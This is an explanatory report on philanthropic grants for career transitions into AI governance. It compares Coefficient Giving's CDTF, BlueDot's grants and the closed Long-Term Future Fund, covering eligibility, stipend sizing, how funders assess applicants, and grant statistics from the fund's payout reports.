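# Career transition and upskilling grants for entering AI governance and policy

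## What the grants pay for and who offers them

AI governance is work on the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, including research on them. Many people who want to do this work need to learn something first, such as machine learning for a lawyer or how a bill becomes law for an engineer. A transition grant pays for an individual's living costs, study or internship during a move into a new field. A grant mainly for study is usually called an upskilling grant.

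The funders are philanthropic, and most see AI governance as one way to reduce global catastrophic risks. From the same budgets, they also pay for technical AI safety (research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend) and often for biosecurity, so governance accounts for only part of each published total.

People on transition grants have no employer, so they arrange their own health insurance and workspace and file their own taxes. For example, BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that teaches courses on AI safety and also makes grants, has recipients of its *Career Transition Grants* sign an agreement that rules out any employment, worker or contractor relationship.

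A fellowship usually provides a host, a cohort and mentors. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory that includes policy tracks, lists only programmes with a defined cohort, curriculum or mentorship, and warns that most recruit once or twice a year in short windows. Transition grant applicants write their own plans and can generally apply in any month, but they have to find their own teachers.

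Funders also pay organisations to train people. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that operated as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long funded both individuals and organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists fellowships, internships and bootcamps as projects that an organisation applies to run. The money may support the same sort of person as a direct grant, but the organisation picks who gets it.

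Transition grants in AI governance can pay for study, work experience or time to explore the field. A degree is often the largest expense. *Career development and transition funding* (CDTF), Coefficient Giving's programme for individuals, gives the example of a person who wants to attend law school or take a master's in public policy in order to work in government. The programme also covers living costs during unpaid internships, such as those at think tanks. Its own example is a biosecurity internship, but it does not restrict internships to that field. It also funds online courses, professional certificates, a few months of self-study and job applications, and a professor's sabbatical to explore AI governance.

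One person may use several of these in turn. Cecil Abungu, who came from constitutional law, spent his first CDTF grant on a year of AI governance research at two institutes and his second on a doctorate in law and AI at Cambridge. Other grants only cover a short wait between commitments. One Long-Term Future Fund grantee needed two months' living costs before starting at an American think tank.

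### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years the other main source of such money. It was part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now houses. CEA is a charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. From 2017 the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. Those figures cover everything it funded, including technical research, biosecurity and grants to organisations.

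Open Philanthropy launched its own programme in 2020, mainly to pay for graduate study by people early in their careers. It later opened the programme to older applicants, merged a separate biosecurity scholarship into it, and gave it its present name.

Applicants could apply to both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, but Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. The LTFF's managers made their own decisions, so applying to both gave an applicant two separate assessments. However, if Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about funding this work, both sources could have shrunk at once. The LTFF tried to reduce this dependence in 2023 with Open Philanthropy's help. For six months, Open Philanthropy added two dollars to every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Some of the same dependence may persist today, since Open Philanthropy also funded BlueDot's courses,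 although that does not show who pays for BlueDot's grants.

The LTFF closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives a departing manager's personal account of the reasons, and notes that colleagues might disagree. One reason was that the managers, who had mostly made grants part-time while doing research or running organisations, now saw better uses for their time. Another was that few others funded AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran large programmes, including some for career transitions and policy.

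The legal reason matters more for governance. Most of the LTFF's grants were comfortably within what CEA could do, but a good share of those that most excited this manager were not. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. They took disproportionate time and exposed CEA to disproportionate risk, and the manager came to consider only grants CEA could readily handle.

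Other funders' rules illustrate the difficulty. A charity has to show that its money served a charitable purpose, which is simpler when the recipient is also a charity. Lightcone Commons, a newer grant platform, has an extra step for individuals. Its staff decide whether the person's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity takes legal responsibility for the project (*Apply for funding*). Political work faces further limits. For example, BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* cannot pay for party-political donations or campaigning.

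A transition grant in governance can easily fall into two of the LTFF's awkward categories, because it pays an individual for work close to policy. Some applicants may therefore have missed out on funding for reasons unrelated to their merit, though the announcement gives no count. Its author called CEA's caution reasonable and described the decision to leave as a matter of preference. Such grants remain within the scope of the fund that replaced the LTFF, and CEA is trying to reduce the friction.

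About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects aimed at the long-run future, and about $0.9 million went to seed the new fund. Most of the larger share was for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank projects, funders choose whose rankings to follow, and funders who want the same project split its cost. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* now reports that the round has been decided.

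### What is open in December 2026

Three programmes now matter most to someone moving into AI governance. CDTF was accepting applications "until further notice" in July 2026, and no notice of closure has surfaced since. In May, Coefficient Giving announced that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot "for the next several weeks" but make the final decisions itself. That arrangement may have ended by December. If it is still in place, an applicant to both organisations gets less of a second opinion than it seems.

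BlueDot's Career Transition Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000. By November 2026, BlueDot had awarded 84 of them across AI safety and biosecurity combined, totalling $5.3 million and averaging about $63,000. Requests below $20,000 go to its Rapid Grants programme, whose 1,359 awards total $4.3 million and average just over $3,000. Rapid Grants also pay for events, travel and computing, so the programme's total is a poor guide to how many people changed careers. Both programmes were open in late November, according to *Grants*, BlueDot's overview of its programmes.

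EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* replaces the LTFF. It accepts applications at any time from individuals and organisations, and typically grants $10,000 to $150,000. Its scope includes policy analysis and training practitioners, so it could fund a move into governance, but it emphasises new projects. The fund is also small so far. Its seed money would pay for 18 grants of $50,000 across everything it funds, and any further grants depend on fundraising. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page for donors, the fund launched in August 2026 and Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it.

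Lightcone Commons also accepts applications from individuals. It planned to hold a round about every three months, a schedule that suits someone with a project better than someone whose internship starts in five weeks.

### Whether organisations are the scarcer resource

The emphasis on new projects comes from EA Funds' argument that the field has fellowships, courses and research programmes to develop people, but much less to start the organisations that would employ them. If that is right, the case for transition grants is weaker, because one more upskilling grant mostly adds another candidate for too few jobs. The fund's managers also expect a lot of new money from people who have become rich from AI; one estimate they rely on is $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all of philanthropy. Only organisations that can hire will be able to absorb that much, and they take time to build.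 The managers admit that good founders are hard to find, but they think more people would try if it cost less, and that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of Coefficient Giving's funding depends on two stock-market listings. If the listings disappoint, new organisations will compete with existing ones for much the same budgets, and it will be less clear that the field needs more organisations.

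Before the new fund existed, BlueDot had taken nearly the opposite view. *The Bridge*, its plan for grants to people with strong track records, argues that the field's "biggest bottleneck isn't ideas or funding" and that the hard part is getting the right people to commit fully. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both require people to leave their jobs and BlueDot counts founding a project among the things they might do next. They disagree over what those people should do after leaving. BlueDot has spent more on individuals, with the $5.3 million for career transitions compared with $1.5 million for 19 Seed Grants to new projects and organisations.

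In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety initiatives. It also requested proposals from organisations that promote effective giving or help people into high-impact careers, across many causes, and awarded about $13 million to 28 of them. It had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at 25%, but it received nearly 500. The high number fits EA Funds' belief that programmes for developing people are plentiful. It is also a reason to distrust anyone's impression of what is scarce, since a large and well-informed funder was wrong by a factor of about ten.

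The argument seems weaker for governance than for technical safety. Many governance jobs are in existing ministries, legislatures, regulators and companies, so someone who takes a law degree and then joins a regulator does not need a philanthropist to found a new organization. The argument is stronger for people who hope to work at specialist AI governance think tanks, which depend on philanthropic funding.

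### From form to payment

Suppose a competition lawyer wants a grant to spend six months writing about AI liability and applying to think tanks. BlueDot's application form takes about 45 minutes. The lawyer describes recent work and links to samples, sets out milestones, explains how the work could eventually reduce catastrophic risk, and attaches a simple budget. Staff first check whether another BlueDot programme would suit the request better. If the application looks promising, they may read a sample, ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or call a reference. They interview selected applicants about any remaining doubts. BlueDot and the lawyer then agree on the amount, the duration and any milestones, and BlueDot arranges payment. A decision takes about two weeks.

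CDTF applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a two-page CV, academic transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Some also have a short video interview. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and may decide sooner on request. People can apply before a university has admitted them. One application covers several law schools and policy schools if the applicant has one career in mind, but someone deciding between policy school and a history doctorate submits two.

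After the award, the two programmes ask for different things.

| | Coefficient Giving (CDTF) | BlueDot (Career Transition Grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Yes, including law and public policy | Generally no |
| Paid work during the grant | Possible, but the recipient must report it | No full-time or part-time job alongside |
| If circumstances change | Funder may alter the amount or the period | Unspent money goes back on taking a full-time job |
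| Reporting | Other income, and changes of enrolment for students | Weekly updates, regular check-ins, a final report |
| Country | Any | 23 excluded, among them China and India |

This nearly settles the choice for anyone who plans to enter policy through a degree. BlueDot believes that for most people a master's or doctorate is not the most direct way into useful work. That may well be true for a machine-learning engineer, but it is less convincing for someone seeking a legal post in government, which may require a degree. BlueDot does allow exceptions.

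CDTF grants are also one-off by default. Most last less than a year, with doctorates the main exception, and programme staff have guessed that most recipients find paid work within that time. Those who don't cannot count on a renewal. This risk is greatest for people who give up a secure job, so they have good reason to settle the length of the grant before resigning.

### How large a stipend

In 2023, the LTFF published a rule of thumb for stipends, written mainly for AI safety researchers. The manager handling an application estimated what the applicant would earn in industry for similar work where they planned to live, and took roughly 70% of that. If the applicant had asked for about that much, the manager left the request alone. Otherwise, the manager might adjust it based on the applicant's track record and other factors, more readily downwards than upwards, and two senior people then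 reviewed the amount. The rule was meant to spare people a huge sacrifice while saving money and deterring applicants who only wanted an easy income.

For a hypothetical engineer who could expect to earn $120,000 a year, 70% is $84,000, or $42,000 for a six-month grant, before tax and insurance. The real discount is larger than 30%. One LTFF manager estimated that self-employed people need 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, $84,000 as a grant is worth about as much as a salary of $60,000 to $70,000.

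The engineer's comparison salary is fairly easy to find, because companies hire people to do similar work. For a policy applicant, several salaries could serve as the comparison, and they differ widely. Suppose the competition lawyer earns $200,000 at a firm, while a think-tank post in the same city pays $70,000 (both figures are invented). The rule gives $140,000 a year if the comparison is the firm salary and $49,000 if it is the think-tank salary. The phrase "similar work" suggests using the think-tank salary, but the aim of sparing people a huge sacrifice suggests using the firm salary.

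When the LTFF published the rule, a reader asked why it did not use academic pay as the benchmark. One answer was that professors are partly compensated with prestige and tenure, which a grant cannot provide. The same is largely true of policy jobs, where a modest salary often comes with access and standing, so a stipend based on that salary would leave out part of the job's value. BlueDot uses no formula and agrees each amount based on the person's plan and needs, which gives applicants less information for drawing up a budget.

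## What funders look for in people without a policy record

CDTF, the LTFF and BlueDot have all accepted applications from people who have never worked in policy. All three want evidence that the applicant will be good at policy work, but they differ on what counts as evidence. Each funder's criteria cover its whole programme, so they also apply to technical AI safety and biosecurity. The LTFF column in this table comes from eligibility rules the fund published in 2023.

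| | Coefficient Giving (CDTF) | LTFF | BlueDot (Career Transition Grants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of ability | Skills that could lead to a substantial contribution | Experience, credentials or a remarkable application | Concrete recent action, or strong work in another field |
| Knowledge of the risks | Prefers people who have engaged with them deeply | Strong interest in a priority area, for career support | A causal link between the planned work and lower risk |
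| A plan that survives uncertainty | Critical, fairly detailed thinking, even if the plan may fail | No separate rule | Something useful at the end even if the first path fails |
| A difference made by the money | May refuse people with equivalent support | No separate rule | Must improve the move, which might happen anyway |

Interest in the risks matters more for a transition grant than for most other grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) did not require people running high-impact projects to share its concern for the long-term future, but it expected anyone seeking career support to have a strong interest in a priority area. A funder that pays for a report gets the report whatever its author believes, but the value of funding a law degree depends almost entirely on what the graduate then chooses to do. *May 2021* (2021), one of the LTFF's payout reports, describes how Asya Bergal, who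 chaired the fund, talked to a biosecurity student she did not know about his motives and plans before funding him. She called such funding a bet that the person would eventually do the work the fund cared about.

Coefficient Giving accepts plans that are uncertain or even unlikely to work, but it wants applicants to think through which careers the grant might open up and how entering one would reduce the risk. The competition lawyer who wants to write about AI liability and apply to think tanks has covered only the first question, and still needs to explain what a think tank's work on liability could change.

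The funders disagree most about the counterfactual, meaning what the person would have done without the grant. Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who cannot find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding comes with serious conditions, such as teaching duties or limits on their research. For BlueDot, it is enough that the grant would let the applicant start sooner, work full-time or attempt something more ambitious, even if they could make the move without it. Someone who would otherwise save up for a year before moving could satisfy both funders, because they have no equivalent support. The funders differ over applicants who already hold a comparable offer. Coefficient Giving's CDTF may refuse them outright. BlueDot has no such exclusion, though these applicants may struggle to explain what a second grant would add.

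### Experienced outsiders and new graduates

Open Philanthropy also published a more specific list for governance alone. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) describes 12 kinds of people Hazell hoped would apply to CDTF, based partly on conversations with experts in the field. Four have scientific or technical backgrounds: a chip or cloud-computing engineer, a machine-learning researcher, an information security specialist, and a biologist who has worked on biosecurity policy. Another four come from law and policy: a Washington policy professional, a technology or antitrust lawyer, a national security expert who knows treaties, and a specialist in technical standards. The rest are an economist who studies growth, an academic who could lead a research institution, a manager with at least ten years' experience, and a good researcher and writer suited to journalism.

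Eleven of the 12 people Hazell describes already have a profession or a decade of work behind them. The exception is the writer, whom Hazell describes only by skills. "No policy record" therefore covers two very different kinds of applicant. The chip engineer has never drafted a briefing but knows things that few people in government know, while the new graduate has neither policy nor professional experience.

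Hazell warned that there were many other promising profiles, and CDTF's examples include a final-year undergraduate. Still, the list suggests that a new graduate has a stronger case for funding for a degree or an internship than for six months of independent policy research.

More recent evidence supports this, although little of it concerns governance. MATS Research, which runs a mentored programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, only a few of them about governance. The main gap in governance was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Reading can fix some of that, but not a poor sense of political timing or an inability to work with opponents. MATS Research concluded that time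 inside a congressional office, an agency or a think tank is far more valuable than a policy project completed alone. If that is right, paying someone's rent during an unpaid internship will often help them more than paying them to write at home.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, found signs of demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy skills. Its author was less certain about governance than about any other type of work, and some of the evidence is unpublished. The review also notes that some government posts require a particular citizenship, security clearance or degree, regardless of talent.

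Employers also want seniority. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which senior management posts were among the hardest to fill. The hiring managers BlueDot staff spoke to for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Their ideal policy lead had worked directly with government and had a network there, but they would also accept an excellent record on similar projects outside the field if the person had engaged seriously with AI risk. BlueDot adds that employers see its free course as a strong sign of motivation, though it has an interest in saying so.

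The new graduate's other main route, a fellowship, is crowded. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from an AI governance research organisation, puts its fellowship's acceptance rate at around 0.5%, with 60 to 70 places in each cohort. That implies at least 12,000 applications per cohort, so a rejection is very weak evidence against an applicant. Funding graduates instead means looking further ahead. A funder that pays for a three-year law degree starting in 2027 is betting that the field will still be short of people with that training in 2030.

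### What can stand in for a track record

A track record is past work that an assessor can inspect and that is of the same kind as the proposed work. Newcomers have none, so funders have to rely on other evidence, all of which can mislead.

Work in another field can show that a person finishes things and does them well, but only if the assessor can judge that work. Adam Shimi, a computer scientist, asked the LTFF for $60,000 for a year of AI safety research. He had a doctorate in distributed computing and a paper at a leading conference, but only six citations. Adam Gleave, an LTFF manager, did not know the field well enough to assess the papers, so he relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI, especially a literature review that Gleave admired.

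Another remedy is to ask a specialist. *Select examples of adverse selection* (Zhang, 2023) describes an academic who proposed an apparently new line of research to the LTFF. A scientist in an adjacent field told Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund, that such research was common in that field. An engineer assessing a lawyer's court filings would also need a specialist's help.

A writing sample is closer to the job. MATS Research's interviewees said that governance work consists largely of explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. A good two-page memo shows whether someone can do the written part, but not whether they can keep the trust of an official who disagrees with them. The interviewees thought such social skills separated successful policy candidates from equally strong analysts who struggled. An editor, co-author or language model may also have done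 much of the work on the sample.

References can help make up for the lack of a policy record. Hiring managers told MATS Research that they learned most from having worked with a candidate, or from a strong endorsement by a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because every professor praises their students. These preferences favour people who already know someone in the field. A civil servant's line manager may be an excellent judge of policy work, but an AI safety funder does not know how readily that manager praises people.

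For very small grants, a light check may be enough, because a thorough investigation could easily cost more than the mistake it would prevent. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) reports a grant of $1,571 to Fabio Haenel to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy. Haenel had a master's in international relations, and the head of EA Funds had met him and formed a good impression. Bergal left it to Haenel to judge whether the course was useful.

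BlueDot weighs recent action heavily, such as research, organising or policy work that applicants have already begun. Months of unpaid effort are harder to fake than a personal statement, and pretence is a concern when the sums are large. After approving $250,000 for an undergraduate biology degree, Bergal worried that such funding was unusually likely to attract people who feign interest in a priority cause (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*). But unpaid effort takes free time, which someone with a demanding job and small children may not have without a transition grant. BlueDot partly allows for this by accepting professional achievements as evidence.

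The most direct test is a small first grant. In December 2020, Josh Jacobson asked a committee that included EA Funds and Open Philanthropy for $106,000 to research productivity and physical safety rather than governance. The committee offered $53,000, and the other half if his progress report after six months was satisfactory. BlueDot's Rapid Grants could serve a similar purpose for a newcomer. Funders do act on the results of earlier grants. Zhang thought mediocre results were perhaps the most common reason for rejection among his examples.

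It is unclear how long such a test should last. Some of the people MATS Research interviewed said three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could screen four or five times as many candidates. Short trials are even harder to judge in policy work, because a good briefing may have no visible effect until a committee takes up the subject a year later.

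Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but a lot of guesswork remains. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. If the correlation were 0.4, a figure chosen only for illustration, the assessment would account for 16% of the variation in performance. If both measures also followed a normal distribution, a candidate in the top half of the assessments would have about a 63% chance of ending up in the top half of performers, compared with 50% for one picked at random. That improvement is valuable across 100 grants, but it doesn't justify much confidence about any one of them.

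### Two grants for degrees

The LTFF's grant to Gabriel Mukobi shows how the fund's managers weighed this sort of evidence. He received $40,680 for nine months of tuition for a master's in computer science at Stanford, where he planned to do technical research useful to AI governance. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain the reasoning in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024.

In his favour, Mukobi had a perfect grade average as a Stanford undergraduate, had taken six graduate-level courses, and had done difficult internships in technical AI safety. He had also founded and led the university's AI alignment group. Some managers doubted the research directions he proposed, but they gave this little weight because the grant was mainly meant to build his skills. They were also unsure how valuable master's degrees are in general.

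The managers then compared him with MATS programme graduates close to the funding bar, the lowest expected value at which the fund would make a grant. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at finding strategic directions and motivating himself. A master's student also gets more social support than an independent researcher, and the degree would help if he later wanted a doctorate or a policy job. However, he might get less mentoring on AI safety than those MATS graduates would. This comparison probably influenced the decision more than any item on his CV, because it showed what else the money could fund.

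Mukobi later reported that the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications that got favourable press coverage, and he got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. He also graduated in March rather than June and did not need all the money. These good results are self-reported, and the fund chose to highlight this grant partly because it was interesting. It sounds as if he might have taken the degree anyway, with less time for research. If so, the grant helped him but wasn't essential, which is the kind of difference BlueDot accepts. His case is also a weak guide for applicants from outside the field, because his ability was obvious without a policy record.

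It is harder to learn what funders look for from grants for public policy degrees. In the December 2021 payout report, Bergal and colleagues list $121,672 for Caroline Jeanmaire, covering two years of a public policy doctorate in Europe with a focus on promoting AI safety. The entry is one line long and gives no reason for the grant. Bergal explained that the managers had shortened their write-ups because they were making more grants with limited time.

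The same report explains more fully a $90,000 grant to Chad DeChant, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science and wanted to combine technical safety with policy. Gleave supported the grant partly because many of the relevant jobs require a PhD. The same reasoning should apply to a public policy doctorate when the applicant can name jobs that require one.

### People other funders have turned down

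Gleave was often reluctant to fund doctorates because of adverse selection. Governments, universities and supervisors already pay for many of them, and most of the people the LTFF would have liked to fund could easily get that money, so its applicants were disproportionately people whom other funders had rejected. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a doctorate in AI safety. Elders was not a British citizen and was ineligible for most of the usual funding, so not having it did not count against him. Elders later received five offers.

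If an applicant for a policy degree couldn't apply for a scholarship because of their nationality or because its deadline had passed, they should say so. Otherwise, the assessor may assume that they applied and were rejected.

CDTF's rule about equivalent support probably makes adverse selection worse, because it excludes some applicants whom another funder has just judged worth funding. The rule is reasonable, since money for someone who already has enough achieves little, but it means CDTF has to rely more on its own assessment of the remaining applicants.

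According to Zhang, a new funder may not know about problems in an applicant's past. Some applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant and given no explanation, and others faced credible allegations of plagiarism or faking data. The LTFF often could not share such information publicly, and some donors had backed projects assuming the LTFF would fund them, when it had already rejected them.

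Caution also has drawbacks. In one case, Zhang was still looking into minor concerns about an applicant when another funder paid for the work, and he later became fairly sure that none of his worries had come true. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that several rejections rested on a single person's judgement, and that funders who share such judgements privately lose the benefit of deciding independently. Zhang also said that the LTFF did not usually give rejected applicants such detailed reasons. A rejected newcomer may therefore be unable to tell whether the problem was their ability, their plan or a rumour.

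### When a mistake harms other people

A novice in policy can do more damage than an unproductive researcher, who mostly wastes the funder's money. For example, a novice might irritate a legislator's staff so much that they stop taking calls from anyone who works on AI risk.

A common argument for funding untested people assumes that failure does little harm. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, made a version of this argument in 2021 when supporting the Legal Priorities Project, a young group that hoped to influence policymakers through legal research. He thought it often made sense to fund new organisations without long records if the case for them was plausible and no large downside was apparent. In his view, success could be very valuable, failure would waste some effort, and either would teach the funder something about the area.

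A reader of Zhang's essay who worked at Manifund, another grant platform, illustrated the same idea with numbers. Suppose one of 100 projects is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of them gives a total of +600, so a funder should worry more about missing the winner than about the four failures. But if two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding everything gives −1,000, and careful screening becomes essential. The Manifund employee believed that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad. That seems right for someone studying public policy or working as a junior analyst under supervision, but it is a less safe assumption for a newcomer who wants to lobby ministers alone.

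When its managers disagreed, the LTFF generally sided with the more optimistic ones. If one manager was very excited about a grant and the others were neutral, the fund tended to make it, on the theory that it would find more big successes by backing strong individual enthusiasm than mild agreement. In one case, the lead investigator strongly supported giving $99,330 to a group that maintains websites and other infrastructure for AI safety. Two other managers who had examined it closely were unconvinced, but the grant passed in a vote.

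This policy of following the keenest manager helps newcomers with unusual backgrounds, because they need to convince only one manager instead of a committee. It is riskier for grants that could do harm. Zhang warned of the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each act alone and the one who most overestimates the action's value tends to go ahead. The policy has a similar weakness unless a colleague who sees a serious danger can stop the grant.

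Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote in 2023 that he was generally sceptical of people who do policy work without first holding lower-stakes positions in similar areas. He was explaining his support for a $98,000 grant for Jeffrey Ladish, an information security specialist setting up an organisation to explain AI risks to the public, companies and government. Parikh was reassured because Ladish took the possible harms seriously and was developing his plans with more experienced policy professionals.

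Outsiders like Ladish can be worth the risk because people who have only worked in policy rarely know how attackers steal data or how factories make chips. Hazell's profiles are based on much the same idea. An experienced partner can supply the political judgement an outsider lacks, but probably cannot learn chip design in six months.

Parikh's scepticism also supports one kind of transition grant, which covers living costs during the lower-stakes job he had in mind. In policy, that job is often an unpaid or badly paid internship. A graduate on a placement in a legislator's office, for example, has a supervisor who can catch their early mistakes. A graduate who asks for the same money to start an advocacy campaign would probably need a much stronger record, or an experienced colleague who has already agreed to help run it.

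## What the grant records show

The LTFF made more than half of its grants, and spent about half of its money, between January 2022 and March 2024. Two payout reports cover this period. They include everything the fund supported, from technical AI safety to biosecurity and rationality meetups, so none of the totals in this table is for AI governance alone.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
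|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Mean grant | about $37,200 | about $38,000 |
| Grants per month | 20 | 13 |
| Accepted, out of all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The first column draws on *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and the second on Zhang and colleagues. When money ran short, the fund made fewer grants and an applicant's chances roughly halved, but the mean grant hardly changed. The mean is a poor guide to what an individual could expect, because grants to organisations pull it up. The largest governance grant in the first period, for example, was $401,537 to GovAI for salaries and overheads.

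Desk rejections, which managers make without a full assessment, fell from about 25% to about 19% of applications, so the extra rejections came from proposals that managers had fully assessed.

### Why acceptance halved

The main cause was the funding bar, which the fund first raised at the end of 2022, when there was less money for long-term causes generally. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Reducing the first period's acceptance rate by 28% gives about 27%. This figure is rough because the higher bar already applied in the period's last few months, but it suggests that the first rise explains only part of the fall to 19.3%.

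The fund then raised the bar several more times because its own cash was running out. In early July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar. Some applicants did not know this. One who had applied in late April wrote that the fund had not answered two emails over four months, and a manager apologised. The median response time in the first period had been 29 days.

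The fund's bar for approving grants peaked around September 2023. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report, donations had let the fund lower it to about its level in early 2023. The same proposal could therefore have failed in September and passed the following spring.

Application numbers explain less of the fall. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, but the acceptance rate among fully assessed applications only slipped from 54%, Bergal and colleagues' figure for late 2021, to 50%, because the fund had more money to give. Applications reached 90 a month in early 2023, bringing the average for the whole first period to about 74. The second period's average was almost the same, at 75 a month (825 applications in total).

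A backlog may have added to the pressure. The first period's acceptance rate implies that managers had decided on about 900 of the nearly 1,200 applications, and some of the rest were probably still waiting when the second period began.

EA Funds' public grants database lists individual awards, including those made after March 2024. EA Funds will keep using it for the Transformative AI Fund and has promised quarterly reports with totals by cause area, the first before the end of 2026. Those totals would provide information that was missing in 2023, when a manager told a reader that they had no good breakdown of the LTFF's money by cause.

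### Eleven grants for entering governance

Without a breakdown, the only way to find governance transition grants is to read the lists. The next table lists 11 grants to individuals who were studying, doing an internship, exploring careers or waiting for a job to start, and whose stated purpose mentioned governance, policy or a policy employer. Two of these grants, for the advocacy internship and the wait for a think-tank job, do not mention AI.

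| Purpose | Awarded | Amount | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internship in policy advocacy | March 2022 | $12,600 | 3 months | $4,200 |
| Study before a science and technology policy PhD at Harvard | June 2022 | $17,220 | Not stated | – |
| Online public policy course, to move from machine learning to governance | July 2022 | $2,732 | Not stated | – |
| Study of AI safety and chip supply chains before a governance programme | October 2022 | $11,500 | 4 months | $2,875 |
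| Exploring careers in AI governance | January 2023 | $20,000 | 3 months | $6,667 |
| Testing fit for social science research on governance | March 2023 | $9,000 | 8 months | $1,125 |
| Living costs before joining a US think tank | March 2023 | $12,000 | 2 months | $6,000 |
| Study of AI safety, and research on governing AI through hardware | March 2023 | $48,000 | 3 months | $16,000 |
| Study of AI safety before joining the UK Civil Service | April 2023 | $14,488 | 6 months | $2,415 |
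| Unpaid AI governance internship at a think tank | September 2023 | $7,700 | 3 months | $2,567 |
| Study of the economic governance of AI | February 2024 | $7,000 | 4 months | $1,750 |

The median grant is $12,000, about a third of the fund's mean grant. The 11 grants total $162,240, less than 1% of what the fund paid out over the two periods. A looser definition would add a few more, such as $3,640 for AI policy studies at Oxford and $800 for the admissions fee of a master's in public administration, but even twice the total would be under 2% of the payout.

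Monthly rates range from $1,125 to $16,000, so the highest is about 14 times the lowest. Without the hardware grant, which also paid for research, it is about six times the lowest. The fund's rule of thumb, 70% of an industry salary, cannot explain this range on its own. It would imply that the person on $1,125 a month could otherwise have earned about $19,000 a year, and the person on $16,000 about $274,000. The first figure makes more sense if the work was part-time or the person had other income. Some amounts also include course fees, and living costs differ a great deal between cities. An applicant who copied a monthly rate from this table could easily ask for far too little.

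A useful grant can be a small top-up to existing income. In late 2021 the fund gave $8,000 over five months to someone finishing a PhD in AI governance, whose stipend was low for an expensive city. Adam Gleave, who assessed that grant, had estimated the value of a top-up for a technical student in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. He guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would add two to eight productive hours a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200.

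Stipends for research projects are a separate category, because the fund was buying a piece of work as well as helping someone's career. They also tended to pay more:

- Alexander Lintz received $69,940 for six months of independent work on AI governance and strategy, or about $11,700 a month.
- Kristy Loke received $10,000 for two months to finish a GovAI project, and $50,000 for six months of further research.
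- Morgan Simpson received $32,653 for six months, including research costs, to write two white papers and a series of case studies.
- An unnamed grantee received $8,000 for two months' work on export restrictions for AI chips.

These six stipends, including a two-month grant of $11,560 to complete a governance report, have a median of about $5,600 a month, compared with $2,875 for the nine transition grants with a stated length. The samples are tiny, but the gap is consistent with people with a track record asking for more and getting it.

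When a reader of the second report asked why so little went to policy, one of the fund's managers answered that few people applied. The manager thought that policy already had many good organisations, and that a job at one of them often suited applicants better than independent work. The manager added that the "EA brand", meaning the fund's association with effective altruism, made policy grants hard to publicise, and that some grants that built up the policy field were not clearly described as such. The true share was therefore probably higher than the lists suggest, but it is unlikely to have been large.

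### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving has published much less about its own programme. In April 2025, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it put CDTF grants for 2022 to 2024 at $6,725,013. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, later put the total at $7,486,651, including 2025 grants, in *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. The difference of $761,638 covers only part of 2025, because Good Ventures last updated the page in June of that year, so it does not show that spending fell sharply.

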